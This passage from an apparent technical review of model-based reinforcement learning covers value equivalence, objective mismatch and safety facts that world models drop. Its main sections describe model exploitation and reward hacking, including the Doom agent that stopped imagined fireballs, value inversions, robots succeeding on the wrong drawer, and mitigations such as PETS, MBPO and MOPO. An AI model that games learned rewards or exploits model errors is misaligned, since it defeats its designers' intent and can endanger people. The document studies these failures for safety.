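A model can also predict the wrong next state and still estimate the value of a move correctly. Suppose the warehouse cart skids at a junction and is equally likely to end up in aisle 3 or aisle 4, each five seconds from the loading bay. A model that always predicts aisle 3 is wrong half the time, but its estimate of the move's value is still correct because the two aisles have the same value.

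Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, build a theory on this observation. Many planning methods improve their value estimates by repeating one update:

new value of a state = expected (reward + g × old value of the next state)

Two models are value equivalent, for a chosen set of policies and value functions, if the Bellman update gives the same result in both models for every policy and function in the set. A planner that uses only those policies and functions gets the same results from either model, so a developer can choose the simpler one.

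Whether a model is accurate enough depends on the chosen set of policies and value functions. If a second task requires a delivery to aisle 4, the two aisles have different values, and the model that always predicts aisle 3 gives a wrong answer. Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or value functions never enlarges the class of equivalent models, and that with enough of them only the true model remains. In an environment with 100 states, four actions and known rewards, four policies (each always taking a different action) and 100 linearly independent value functions are enough to identify the true model.

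They also prove that ordinary training can miss a value-equivalent model the network can represent. It makes the recorded transitions as probable as possible, which spreads the network's capacity over everything in the data. On small problems, such as moving between four rooms and balancing a pole on a cart, models trained for value equivalence led to better policies. The advantage was greatest when the models were too limited to represent everything. MuZero applies much the same principle on a large scale.

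### Better predictions, worse plans

Improving a model's predictions may not improve the agent's behaviour if the model is trained without regard to how it will be used. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. The model is trained to assign high likelihood to recorded transitions, while the planner uses it to choose actions that increase reward, and these two objectives need not agree.

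The researchers compared the likelihoods and rewards of 1,000 models of the pole-balancing task and 2,400 models of a simulated running figure. When they measured likelihood on recordings of expert behaviour, models with higher likelihoods tended to earn more reward. This relationship did not hold on data that covered more of the possible states.

They also built a model that predicted well but led to bad plans. They started with a model with which the planner scored 176 on pole balancing, then searched for changes to the model's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the score without lowering the likelihood of the recorded transitions. The score fell to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. The planned movements were much the same except at one moment, when a small difference in the prediction changed the outcome. Likelihood is averaged over all the recorded transitions,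 but a plan may depend on only a few of them.

The researchers deliberately searched for this model, so its existence doesn't show how often normal training produces one like it. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) do treat the problem as common in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a survey that sorts the many attempts to solve it.

One approach is to make the model most accurate where the agent is likely to go. Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to transitions close to an expert's path, which improved the planner's performance with small datasets. This requires knowing the expert's path beforehand. When the training data was too close to the path, performance declined because the planner strayed to places where the model was no longer useful. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025)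 similarly argues that fitting a model closely to the agent's present behaviour is often acceptable for a single task, but that the mismatch becomes critical when the environment changes.

### Enough for the task, enough for safety

A model tailored to a task may discard a fact that never affected the reward, even if that fact matters for safety. Suppose the cart's reward depends only on delivery time, and a worker steps behind a shelf. In all the recordings, workers moved out of the way before the cart arrived. A latent state that no longer includes the worker therefore predicts the reward just as well as one that does.

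In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) observed this kind of forgetting in the board game Othello. They took a network that had learned to predict the next move and trained it further to output the whole board. Its boards often had pieces wrong, but the legal moves on the incorrect boards frequently matched those on the real boards, so the network had kept enough of the position to predict the next move.

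Wang and colleagues describe a hypothetical robot whose latent state loses the position of an obstacle hidden from view. The model predicts a clear path, the planner chooses it, and a delay in carrying out commands leaves too little time to stop. A better planner wouldn't help, because the choice is correct given the information available to the planner.

Wang and colleagues propose looking for "decision-critical" errors, which change something that matters to safety, such as which plans count as feasible or how the safest plans rank. Whether an error is critical depends on the situation and the planner. Misplacing an obstacle by five centimetres may make no difference in a wide corridor but lead the robot to choose a path that causes a collision in a narrow one. To find such errors, engineers can remove or alter one fact in the latent state and check whether the chosen plan changes. Test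 drives without a collision are weaker evidence that the model is free of these errors, because a hazard it does not account for may never have come up.

In Grimm and colleagues' theory, every added requirement narrows the class of acceptable models, so designers could partly remedy this problem by requiring the model to predict safety costs as well as rewards. The cart's model would then have to track the worker, provided the designers thought to count such accidents and the data contain some.

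### A route planner that gets lost

Researchers can more easily measure what a network has lost when they know the true state of the environment exactly. Vafa, Chen and colleagues therefore used the street map of Manhattan, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way stretches of street. They trained transformers from scratch on routes written as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. Such a network outputs turns, so it is closer to a policy than to a world model. But it has to track where each turn leads to keep its turns legal, so the experiment tests whether good next-step prediction also produces an accurate model of the environment.

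The researchers built three training sets. The first contained the shortest routes between places where real taxis had picked up and dropped off passengers. The second contained the shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, to imitate traffic, and the third contained random walks. All three networks were excellent by the usual standard. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal, and 97% of the routes from the network trained on shortest paths were the shortest possible.

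Vafa and colleagues then applied a stricter test. If two routes reach the same intersection and share a destination, the same continuations should be legal. They scored each network on whether it treated two such routes alike, with 1 as a perfect score. They also introduced detours by replacing some of a network's turns with random legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination.

| Training routes | Same-place score | Valid routes, no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 75% detours |
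|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with altered street lengths | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

Replacing one turn in ten ruined almost every route from the networks trained on shortest paths. Their training data contained only efficient routes, so a detour led to situations the data hardly covered. Random walks cover a much wider range of situations, and the network trained on them performed well until most of its turns were replaced.

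Even that network seemed to have learned an inaccurate map of Manhattan. When the researchers drew the map implied by its routes between 6,400 pairs of places, some streets ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. As a check, they added random mistakes to perfect routes at the same rate as the network's mistakes, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network was very far from having recovered the street map.

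By contrast, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, concluded from the random-walk network's internal activity that it had an accurate map and used it. They could identify the taxi's current intersection from that activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They also edited the activity to "move" the taxi somewhere else. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the network's next turn suited the new location more often than not.

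According to Beckmann and colleagues, the network failed because it lost track of its place on the map. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activity. On a long ride far from the destination, the pattern for the true location weakens, and the pattern for another intersection can become stronger. Training rides typically started nine moves from the destination, but the rides that produced the strange map typically had to cover 32. When the researchers continually strengthened the correct pattern, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the success rate with hostile detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%.

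This is convincing evidence that a tangled output doesn't imply a tangled map. It helps anyone trying to repair the network by showing that the tracking of position needs work. It is less useful to a passenger, because more than a quarter of the detour rides failed even with the correct location strengthened. The evidence also doesn't extend to the two networks trained on shortest paths, where the same technique could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections in one and 17.1% in the other.

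### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked a similar question about physics. They simulated 10 million sequences of planets orbiting a sun and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. On solar systems that were not in its training data, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

Newton's law says that the gravitational force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. A network that had learned this law should need few examples to learn to output the force. The researchers trained their network further on this task, then used a program that searches for a formula to describe its answers. On five samples of solar systems they got five formulas, all wrong, and three of them didn't include distance. When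 the predictor was instead given the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

These formulas describe what the network did after the extra training, not how it originally predicted orbits, which it did extremely well. The missing law may not matter to an agent that only has to know where a planet will be next week, but it would matter to one that fires a thruster. The training data contain no thrusters, so familiar orbits would then be a poor guide.

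Liu and colleagues traced part of the failure to the way the original network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours, and it learned this only roughly. A network needs to represent positions accurately to work out distances, and the force depends on distance.

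Liu's group fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers and trained the network with noise. They found that the law it learned then depended on how many past positions it received. With the last 100 positions as input, the network encoded the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit, as in Johannes Kepler's description. With only the last two, it encoded the force almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999, compared with 0.9 for the longer input). Two positions are enough for Newton's law because they show where the planet is and how fast it is moving.

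However, the network that fitted ellipses made better long-range predictions, because using many past positions protects better against noise than using two. Ranking the networks by prediction error would have picked the one with the less accurate representation of force. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would cope better with unfamiliar situations, but they didn't test this. They also knew how many positions to allow because they knew the right answer in advance, which a developer modelling a kitchen or a city street wouldn't.

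Video generators raise the same question. A generated ball may bounce convincingly because the model has learned something like a law of motion, or because its training data contained many similar bounces. Tests on familiar scenes can't show which explanation is right. A useful test has to use speeds, weights or arrangements of objects that the training data lacked, and measure the motion instead of asking viewers whether it looks right.

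### Will larger models and better training solve this?

Developers can reply that these are the faults of small or badly trained networks. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* makes a version of this argument. It claims that the diversity of physical experience in the training data limits how well a model generalises, and that architecture and computation only determine how efficiently the model approaches that limit.

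The Manhattan experiments fit this view fairly well. The network trained on altered shortest paths had 14 times as much data as the one trained on plain shortest paths, and about 17 times as many parameters, yet it handled detours no better. Training on random walks did improve performance on detours. The random walks were also the largest dataset, so the comparison doesn't fully separate variety from quantity, but the lack of improvement from the earlier increase in data suggests that variety mattered more. A larger network didn't always do better either. Beckmann and colleagues found that a narrower network trained on random walks completed 77.5% of detour rides, compared with 63.1% for the large one.

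Better objectives also helped, but unevenly. When Beckmann and colleagues trained the narrower network to predict its own next latent state as well as the next turn, the share of street connections they could read from it rose from 81.9% to 94.8%, but success with detours rose by only one point. In the orbit experiments, training with noise made long predictions good where they had been useless. Adding data to the binned version helped less and less, but using far fewer bins greatly improved the network's representation of position. These fixes are encouraging, but in each case the researchers had first worked out what was wrong, in an environment where they knew the truth.

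Making reliable rollouts much longer also requires large gains in accuracy. If a model improves from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per step, the share of 100-step rollouts without errors rises from 37% to 90%, but the share for 1,000-step rollouts is only 37%. Under these assumptions, making errors ten times rarer allows rollouts to be about ten times longer with the same chance of being error-free.

Rare dangers are even harder to model because, as the Shanghai team acknowledges, the most important events in physical systems, such as safety-critical failures, may never appear in a fixed training set. A model could then improve on every average measure and still be wrong about the situation in which an accident happens. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) argues that for safe planning a model must also rank policies in the order of their real-world performance, and derives a horizon within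 which the model can avoid serious reversals of that order. Low average error doesn't ensure a correct ranking, especially when a planner searches for the action the model scores highest.

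## When a planner exploits the model's mistakes

Model exploitation happens when a planner or training algorithm selects behaviour that scores well in the world model because the model is wrong. These methods search for the behaviour with the highest predicted score, and a plan can score highly either because it is good or because the model overestimates it. The search therefore favours plans that benefit from the model's errors, so those errors do more harm than if the agent met them only by chance. Searching for high scores is enough to cause this, even if the agent has no intention to cheat.

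### Why a search finds the errors

Suppose the warehouse cart compares plans that each have a true value of 5 points, and the model's estimates scatter around 5 with a standard deviation of 1. With ten plans, the highest estimate averages about 6.5. With 1,000 plans it averages about 8.2, which is 3.2 points above the plan's true value because of model error.

This effect makes the planner too optimistic, but it doesn't necessarily make it choose badly. If the plans' true values vary as much as the errors do, about half of the top plan's apparent advantage is real, so the search is still worthwhile. The serious harm comes from errors much larger than the real differences between plans. Suppose one plan in 1,000 sends the cart through a gap that is too narrow, and the model wrongly predicts a quick delivery that beats every workable plan. The chance that a search includes such a plan is 1%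 with ten plans, 63% with 1,000, and almost 100% with 10,000, the number PlaNet samples for each decision.

Some planners don't sample new plans but adjust one plan step by step in whatever direction lowers its predicted cost. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, describe what can go wrong with a short equation:

predicted cost = true cost − optimism

An adjustment to a plan can lower its predicted cost either by improving the plan or by making the model's prediction more optimistic. The planner uses only the predicted cost, so it can't distinguish between the two.

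### The Doom agent that stopped the fireballs

In the best-known case, from *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), an agent practised dodging fireballs inside a learned copy of a Doom scenario. In early experiments, it found two tricks that don't work in the real game. During some rollouts, it moved in a way that kept the imagined monsters from firing at all. In others, it moved in a way that extinguished fireballs as they began to form.

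The researchers give two reasons why the model was easy to exploit. First, it was only an approximation, and the agent could reach situations unlike those in the training data, where the model's predictions were wrong. Second, the agent's inputs included the recurrent network's internal memory, which was like giving a player access to the game engine's memory as well as the screen. This access helped the agent find movements that manipulated the simulation directly.

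Their remedy was to make the model less predictable. A setting called the temperature controls how randomly the program samples from the network's predicted futures. At a low temperature, it nearly always picks the most probable one. At a high temperature, fireballs move more erratically, and the agent sometimes dies for no visible reason. A second version of the work, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), explicitly presents raising the temperature as a defence against exploitation. Ha and Schmidhuber trained agents at five temperatures and tested each in 100 real games. The table shows the average number of steps survived, out of a maximum of 2,100.

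| Temperature | In the world model | In the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the agents scored almost perfectly in the model but slightly worse than random play in the real environment. At 0.10, the model's monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, because the network could not switch to the less probable continuation in which a fireball forms. Almost any behaviour got a perfect score, so the agent needed no clever trick and had no reason to learn to dodge.

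Higher temperatures made exploits harder to find, but at 1.30 the model was so difficult that the agent's average real score fell, although its play was also less erratic. Finding the best setting, 1.15, required tests in the real game, because scores inside the model fell steadily as the temperature rose. Practice in a world model is meant to reduce the need for such tests.

### When the model reverses a ranking

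A value inversion occurs when the model ranks policy A above policy B, but B is actually better. Suppose a delivery robot can take a short wet corridor or a long dry one. A delivery through the wet corridor earns a reward of 10, but a fall there carries a penalty of 100 and ends the trip. The dry corridor is safe and earns a reward of 5. The model's estimate of the risk of a fall in the wet corridor is 1%, but the true risk is 10%.

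- Value of the wet corridor in the model: 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9
- Value of the wet corridor in reality: 0.90 × 10 − 0.10 × 100 = −1

The dry corridor is worth 5 in both. A robot that trusts the model takes the wet corridor and scores, on average, 6 points less per trip than it would on the dry route. Limited data could easily cause such an error in the model. If the recordings include only ten trips through the wet corridor, there is a 35% chance that none of them contains a fall.

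The two routes are equally good when the risk is about 4.5%, so the robot's choice depends on whether the model's estimate is above or below that figure. A model that put the risk at 5%, half the true value, would still lead the robot to choose the correct corridor.

*JEPA-TTT* (2026) reports value inversions in a world model whose environment had changed since training. In each example shown, the model initially predicted a higher return for the plan that did worse. After it adapted to the new conditions, it ranked the plans correctly.

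*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) mentions a far more serious failure, which it classes as model exploitation. A robotaxi did not model a pedestrian trapped beneath it and drove on, dragging the person along. The car's software may not have arrived at this error through search, but an agent that prefers driving on to staying still because it has lost track of a person is ranking its options wrongly.

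### A theorem about imperfect models

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (May 2026) uses value inversion as its definition of exploitability. Take two models of an environment, one of which can be reality itself. They are exploitable, for a given reward and set of policies, if the set contains a pair of policies that they rank in opposite orders. The main theorem says that such a pair must exist under four conditions:

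1. The environment has finitely many states and actions, and every state is reachable.
2. Each model values some policies more highly than others.
3. The two models do not give exactly the same ranking of policies.
4. The set contains some policy together with every policy that differs from it by a small enough change in its action probabilities.

Two rankings can differ without contradicting each other, so the third condition does not assume the conclusion. For example, a teacher who rounds marks to whole numbers gives some unequal essays the same mark but never puts a worse essay above a better one. The theorem shows that, for large sets of policies, a world model cannot be imperfect in this harmless way.

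The proof uses small adjustments to a policy. Suppose one adjustment adds 3 points of value in the model but only 1 in reality, and another adds 1 in the model and 3 in reality. Making the first adjustment and reversing the second changes the policy's value by 3 − 1 = +2 in the model and by 1 − 3 = −2 in reality, so the old and new policies are an inverted pair.

The same construction works wherever the best direction of change differs between the model and reality. It fails only if the two directions match everywhere. The paper proves that all policies would then have the same ranking in the model as in reality, which the third condition excludes. This step relies on the fact that a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, so agreement in one small region extends to the whole space of policies.

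A sensible algorithm would never consider most of these policies, but the theorem also applies to the set of all near-optimal policies. This set meets the fourth condition because a policy's value changes smoothly with its action probabilities, so a policy that is comfortably near-optimal remains near-optimal after any small adjustment. For a similar reason, the theorem applies to the set of policies that nearly always choose the same action in a given state.

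These inversions can still be harmless. If every policy in the set is within one point of the best achievable in reality, choosing the wrong one loses at most one point. But a developer usually knows only which policies are near-optimal in the model, and in the example those include the wet corridor.

### The link to reward hacking

Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well on the reward as written but does not achieve what the designer wanted. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot told to minimise visible clutter, which might hide things in the wrong cabinets. Model exploitation differs in that the planner takes advantage of errors in the model's predictions rather than a flaw in the reward.

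In both problems, two ways of valuing policies can rank them differently, so the theorem covers both. An earlier result on reward hacking by Joar Skalse and colleagues is a special case. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also shows that any inversion caused by a faulty world model could equally have come from a faulty reward. The constructed reward is positive for whatever the worse policy does more often than the better one. In the corridor example, it would be positive for entering the wet corridor and negative for entering the dry one, which leads to the same bad choice even if the agent knows the true risk.

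The reverse isn't always possible. Suppose an agent earns a point each time it presses a red button, whatever the situation. A faulty reward could give the point for pressing a green button instead. But no mistake in predicting what happens next can make pressing green look better, because the result of a press doesn't affect later rewards.

The two problems also differ when an agent chooses from a finite list of policies. For rewards, under mild conditions, there is always some imperfect reward that never reverses the true ranking. The paper gives a counterexample showing that this guarantee doesn't carry over to world models. The counterexample has three policies, which earn the reward always, sometimes and never, and every possible world model ranks them correctly. It therefore doesn't show that choosing from a short list is dangerous.

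Robots trained in imagination can have both problems, because they often rely on a learned reward model to score success as well as a learned world model. *CriticHack* (2026) isolates the effect of the reward model. A robot policy learned to open a drawer using a reward model's scores, which were based on camera images. Its success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate at which it opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. When the policy learned from the simulator's own record of success instead, only the success rate rose. In one arrangement of a stacking task, training with the reward model raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong object from 20% to 69%.

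Human judges can also make exploitation worse. Bhamidipaty and colleagues describe a person comparing two imagined routes through a maze, one that takes seven steps and one that takes three by passing through a wall. A person asked which route does the task better may well choose the shorter one, and the agent is then rewarded for a physically impossible move. Bhamidipaty and colleagues recommend asking which route looks more realistic instead.

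### How far ahead is it safe to plan?

Small inversions may not matter in practice, so *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also works out when a model can avoid large ones. As in the simulation lemma, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and d is the largest share of probability that the model misplaces in any one step. The designer chooses a tolerance k. An inversion counts only if the model prefers one policy by more than k and reality prefers the other by more than k. No such inversion can exist if the effective horizon is at most

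H = [(1 + k) + √((1 − k)² + 4k/d)] / 2

If the model rates one policy better by more than k when the other is actually better by more than k, its errors about the two policies must add up to more than 2k, so at least one error exceeds k. The simulation lemma limits the error for any one policy, and H is the horizon at which that limit reaches k.

With a tolerance of 1, the formula reduces to H = 1 + 1/√d.

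| Worst-case error d | Safe effective horizon | Discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 0.76 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 0.91 |
| 0.001 | 33 | 0.97 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 0.99 |

Making the model a hundred times more accurate therefore extends the safe horizon only about tenfold.

The paper proves that the formula can't be improved without further assumptions. Suppose the earlier machine, which earns one point per step, has two buttons. One keeps it running and the other has a 1% chance per step of breaking it permanently, but the model swaps their effects. At an effective horizon of 11, always pressing the safe button is worth 11 points and always pressing the risky one is worth 10, so the inversion is 1 point. At a horizon of 100, the same error produces an inversion of almost 50 points.

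These requirements are severe for current agents. DreamerV3's discount factor gives an effective horizon of about 333 steps, so values can be as high as 333. To guarantee a tolerance of 1, which is very strict on that scale, its model could misplace at most about one part in 110,000 of the probability in any situation. If the designer accepted inversions of up to a tenth of the maximum value, one part in 3,000 would be enough.

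In other settings, a tolerance of 1 is far too loose. The corridor rewards run from −100 to 10, so once they are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, a tolerance of 1 corresponds to 110 points. The guarantee would allow inversions far larger than the one in the example. Whenever the penalty for a rare accident is much larger than the reward for an ordinary success, the designer needs a much smaller tolerance, which shortens the safe horizon.

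### What the theorem does not establish

The paper proves less than its title suggests. The proof covers only environments with finitely many states that the agent can observe fully. Robots have continuously varying positions and see only part of their surroundings, and the paper leaves both of these cases to future work.

The condition on the set of policies is also demanding. With S states and A actions, a policy has S × (A − 1) independent probabilities, and the theorem applies only if all of them can be adjusted freely. A neural network with fewer parameters than that can produce only a small part of the possible policies, and the theorem doesn't guarantee an inverted pair among them. The theorem therefore can't explain why the Doom controller exploited its model, because the controller had just 1,088 parameters, too few to meet this condition.

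The basic definition also counts an inversion of a billionth of a point, and the theorem guarantees only that an inverted pair exists. No learning algorithm may ever compare those two policies. The wet corridor is harmful because the model overrates the policy it ranks highest. Experiments are needed to determine how often a search ends with such a policy.

### Exploitation in recent systems

The Doom model was small and learned only from random play, so exploitation might have been a problem only in early systems. Tian, Wen and Li looked for exploitation in three recent world models released by other groups (*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, 2026). In one task, an agent must pass through a door in a wall to reach a goal shown in a picture. The planner used the cross-entropy method with 300 action sequences per round. After every round, the researchers carried out the current plan from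 the same starting point.

Success on 148 problems rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted distance from the goal kept shrinking over the first 30 rounds. The planner had replaced some working plans with failing ones. Of the 122 problems solved in at least one round, the plan after round 30 failed on 64. In all 61 cases where the researchers could compare a working plan with the failing one that replaced it, the model gave the failing plan a better score.

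They also found that the search relied more on the model's errors in later rounds. At round 10, about 85% of the predicted difference between two candidate plans carried over to reality. By round 20, 44% did, so most of the predicted difference was error.

The cause was a mistake in the training data. For each unit of action, the images showed the agent moving two units, but the stored positions changed by only one. The model learned both and underestimated how far actions would move the agent. As a result, the search chose actions that were too large. The model's error on held-out data did not reveal the problem. After the researchers corrected the positions and trained the model further, the success rate after 30 rounds rose from 39% to 82%.

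Limiting actions to the range in the training data reduced the share of lost problems in this task from 52% to 37%. But in a cube-moving task, the share stayed at 16%, because the bad plans combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted. Of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, seven lost 14% to 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost no more than 8%.

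Frequent replanning can hide the problem. The agent at the wall, run with the settings its developers released, stopped each search after ten rounds, before its plans got worse. It solved 88% of the problems by its second plan.

Liu, Fang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a maze for a simulated four-legged robot, using a planner that adjusts its actions step by step. The real distance from the target, measured in the model's latent space, fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first ten steps and was 23.4 after 90. Meanwhile, the model's optimism nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

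They then used the model to pick the best of eight plans, where guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. It picked correctly 27% of the time when the plans were recorded action sequences, but only 12% of the time when they came from a long search. This makes sense because the search had already selected all eight for their high predicted scores, and the remaining differences in those scores were mostly error. A model that is useful for comparing ordinary plans can therefore be useless for comparing plans optimised against it.

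A policy trained in a world model can learn to exploit the same errors. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows an example in which a robot grasps an object in a video world model, but the same commands fail in reality. Training in the model then reinforces the commands that produce these false successes.

*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (Kieto, 2026) followed this process over time in a battle game between two teams of five heroes. The policy practised in imagined episodes of 1,400 steps, and each version was tested in 60 real games from one side of the map. The policy repeatedly reached about 30 wins, then fell to between zero and eight within four to six updates. No measure taken inside the model closely tracked the collapse. The policy was learning to avoid fights, because the model predicted too much reward for safely gathering experience and deaths were penalised.

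The original model predicted the right number of destroyed towers on the games it had learned from, but 1.79 times the true number on the final policy's own games. Kieto stopped the collapse by removing the penalty for deaths, keeping the policy close to the version that had done best in real games, and retraining the model on the policy's newest games. The final policy won 70.2% of its real games from that side. It won none from the other side, but neither did the opponent when it played against itself. The results cover one opponent and mostly single training runs, and the project still used a lot of real experience, about 46,000 games.

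Other systems show little or no exploitation. In *PrimeSim* (2026), 200 training steps inside a world model raised a robot policy's success rate in a physics simulator from 61.7% to 73.2%, and the world model's estimates of success were never off by more than 1.6 percentage points. But the researchers deliberately kept the training short, and the wall experiment suggests that problems may appear only after a longer search. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a task that requires swinging a two-part pendulum upright. The paper attributes the small differences to a short planning horizon and replanning at every step, and warns that its models of other environments may be less accurate.

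Bhamidipaty and colleagues argue that, in practice, planners mostly exploit a model where it has high epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty from a lack of data. Methods that penalise uncertain predictions are based on this idea. The wall task doesn't fit this account well, because the fault there came from wrong labels in the data, not from a lack of data. In all but one of the failing plans, the predicted final state was as close to the training data as a real image would be. Tian and colleagues tried using that distance to separate the failing plans from the working ones, but it did no better than guessing.

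## Limiting how far imagined futures are trusted

Developers can't remove every error from a world model, but they can limit how much an agent relies on the model's predictions. The main methods shorten the imagined rollouts, reduce the predicted reward where the model lacks data, or keep the agent close to recorded behaviour. Several of these methods need an estimate of where the model's predictions are unreliable, and that estimate is often poor.

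### Randomness and ignorance

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. One is randomness in the environment, which causes what researchers call aleatoric uncertainty. The warehouse cart's wheels slip by a slightly different amount each time it brakes, and more data wouldn't make the next slip predictable. The other is a lack of data or knowledge, which causes epistemic uncertainty. If the cart has rarely driven on a wet floor, its model can't reliably predict where it will stop there, but a few hundred wet runs would probably make the predictions reliable.

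A planner should average over randomness, as the cart did with the forklift. It should be more cautious when the uncertainty comes from ignorance, because the model may be wrong in a way that makes a bad plan look good.

Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, showed how a planner can estimate randomness and ignorance separately. Their method, PETS, trains five neural networks to predict the next state. Each network outputs an average and a variance, and the variance represents randomness. To estimate ignorance, PETS trains each network on a different set of recorded transitions, drawn at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. The networks' predictions are nearly the same where data is plentiful but tend to differ where it is scarce.

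Suppose the five networks predict how far the cart will travel before it stops:

| Floor | Predicted averages (metres) | Randomness in each prediction | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 4.0, 4.1, 3.9, 4.0, 4.0 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| Wet | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.3 | 1.4 |

The last two columns are standard deviations. Their squares add up to the total variance:

total variance = average of the networks' variances + variance of the networks' averages

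A single network would give an uncertainty of 0.3 metres on both floors. Chua and colleagues caution that a single network's variance can take arbitrary values on inputs unlike its training data, so it is not a reliable warning.

To score a plan, PETS runs 20 imagined rollouts, divided among the networks, and averages their rewards. It doesn't penalise plans on which the networks disagree, but averaging offers some protection. If one network overestimates a plan's reward, the plan's score rises by only about a fifth of the error, unless other networks make the same mistake.

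To control a simulated running figure, PETS needed an eighth as much experience as Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a strong method that learns without a world model. Ensembles of networks that each predicted a range of possible outcomes did best on three of the four tasks, while a single network that predicted only one outcome did worst.

### Short rollouts from real states

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, limit the number of steps for which the model runs on its own output. Their method, MBPO, repeats four steps:

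1. Train an ensemble of networks on all the real experience so far.
2. Act in the real environment with the current policy and record the result.
3. Pick many recorded states at random. From each one, run the model forward k steps under the current policy, using a randomly chosen network for each prediction.
4. Train the policy on the imagined steps, with 20 to 40 updates for each real step.

The starting states come from every stage of the task, so the agent can practise a long task without long rollouts. But an older policy produced those states, and the current policy might not reach them.

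Janner and colleagues derive a bound that weighs this cost against the model's errors. Let p be the largest shift in action probabilities since the policy that collected the data, m the share of probability that the model misplaces per step under the new policy, and R the largest possible reward. Their bound simplifies to

true value ≥ value in branched rollouts − 2R × [gᵏ·p/(1−g)² + k·m/(1−g)]

The first term in the brackets shrinks as rollouts get longer, and the second grows. Adding the k-th step improves the guarantee as long as gᵏ⁻¹·p is greater than m. With g = 0.99 and p = 0.1, the best length is 69 steps if m is 0.05 and 11 if m is 0.09. If m is 0.1 or more, the best length is zero, which means not using the model.

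An earlier version of the bound always led to that last answer, because it assumed that the model's error would rise by twice the change in the policy. The researchers measured the error and found that it rose more slowly in models trained on more data. The argument for using the model therefore depends on these measurements as well as on proof.

In tests on a simulated one-legged robot, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from one step to 15 during training. Fixed one-step rollouts kept much of the benefit, 200-step rollouts did worse, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to be useful. On a four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after three million. Across the tasks, the model tended to underestimate the policy's real rewards, whereas a policy that exploited the model's errors would lead it to overestimate them.

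Short rollouts can also make a policy short-sighted. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that, in the extreme case, a policy trained only on the rewards within such rollouts doesn't account for the future at all. Like Dreamer, MBPO avoids this by using a critic. It shortens the model's unaided predictions but leaves the discount factor unchanged, so it doesn't bring the agent within the safe horizon described earlier. MBPO also uses the same rollout length in every situation, whereas *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adapts the rollouts to an estimate of where the model is reliable.

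### Reward penalties and halt states

PETS and MBPO keep collecting real experience, so if a bad prediction leads to a bad action, the result becomes training data. An agent that learns only from a fixed set of recordings can't correct its mistakes this way. Two methods published in 2020 address this by making the world model pessimistic.

MOPO, by Tianhe Yu and colleagues, lowers the imagined reward in proportion to the ensemble's uncertainty, as the survey *World Models* explains:

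imagined reward = predicted reward − λ × uncertainty

The designer chooses λ, the strength of the penalty. If the penalty is always at least as large as the amount by which model error could inflate a policy's value, then the policy's value in the real environment is at least as high as its penalised value.

In the two-corridor example, the model valued the wet corridor at 8.9 and the dry one at 5. Suppose the model has little data about the wet corridor, so the penalty there is 5. Suppose also that it has enough data about the dry one to need no penalty. The wet corridor's value falls to 3.9, and the robot correctly takes the dry one.

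The penalty corrected the robot's choice, but the estimate for the wet corridor is still above its true value of −1. If the dry corridor had been worth 3, the robot would still have chosen the wet one. Only a penalty of at least 9.9 would bring the estimate down to the true value, and the designer doesn't know that figure in advance.

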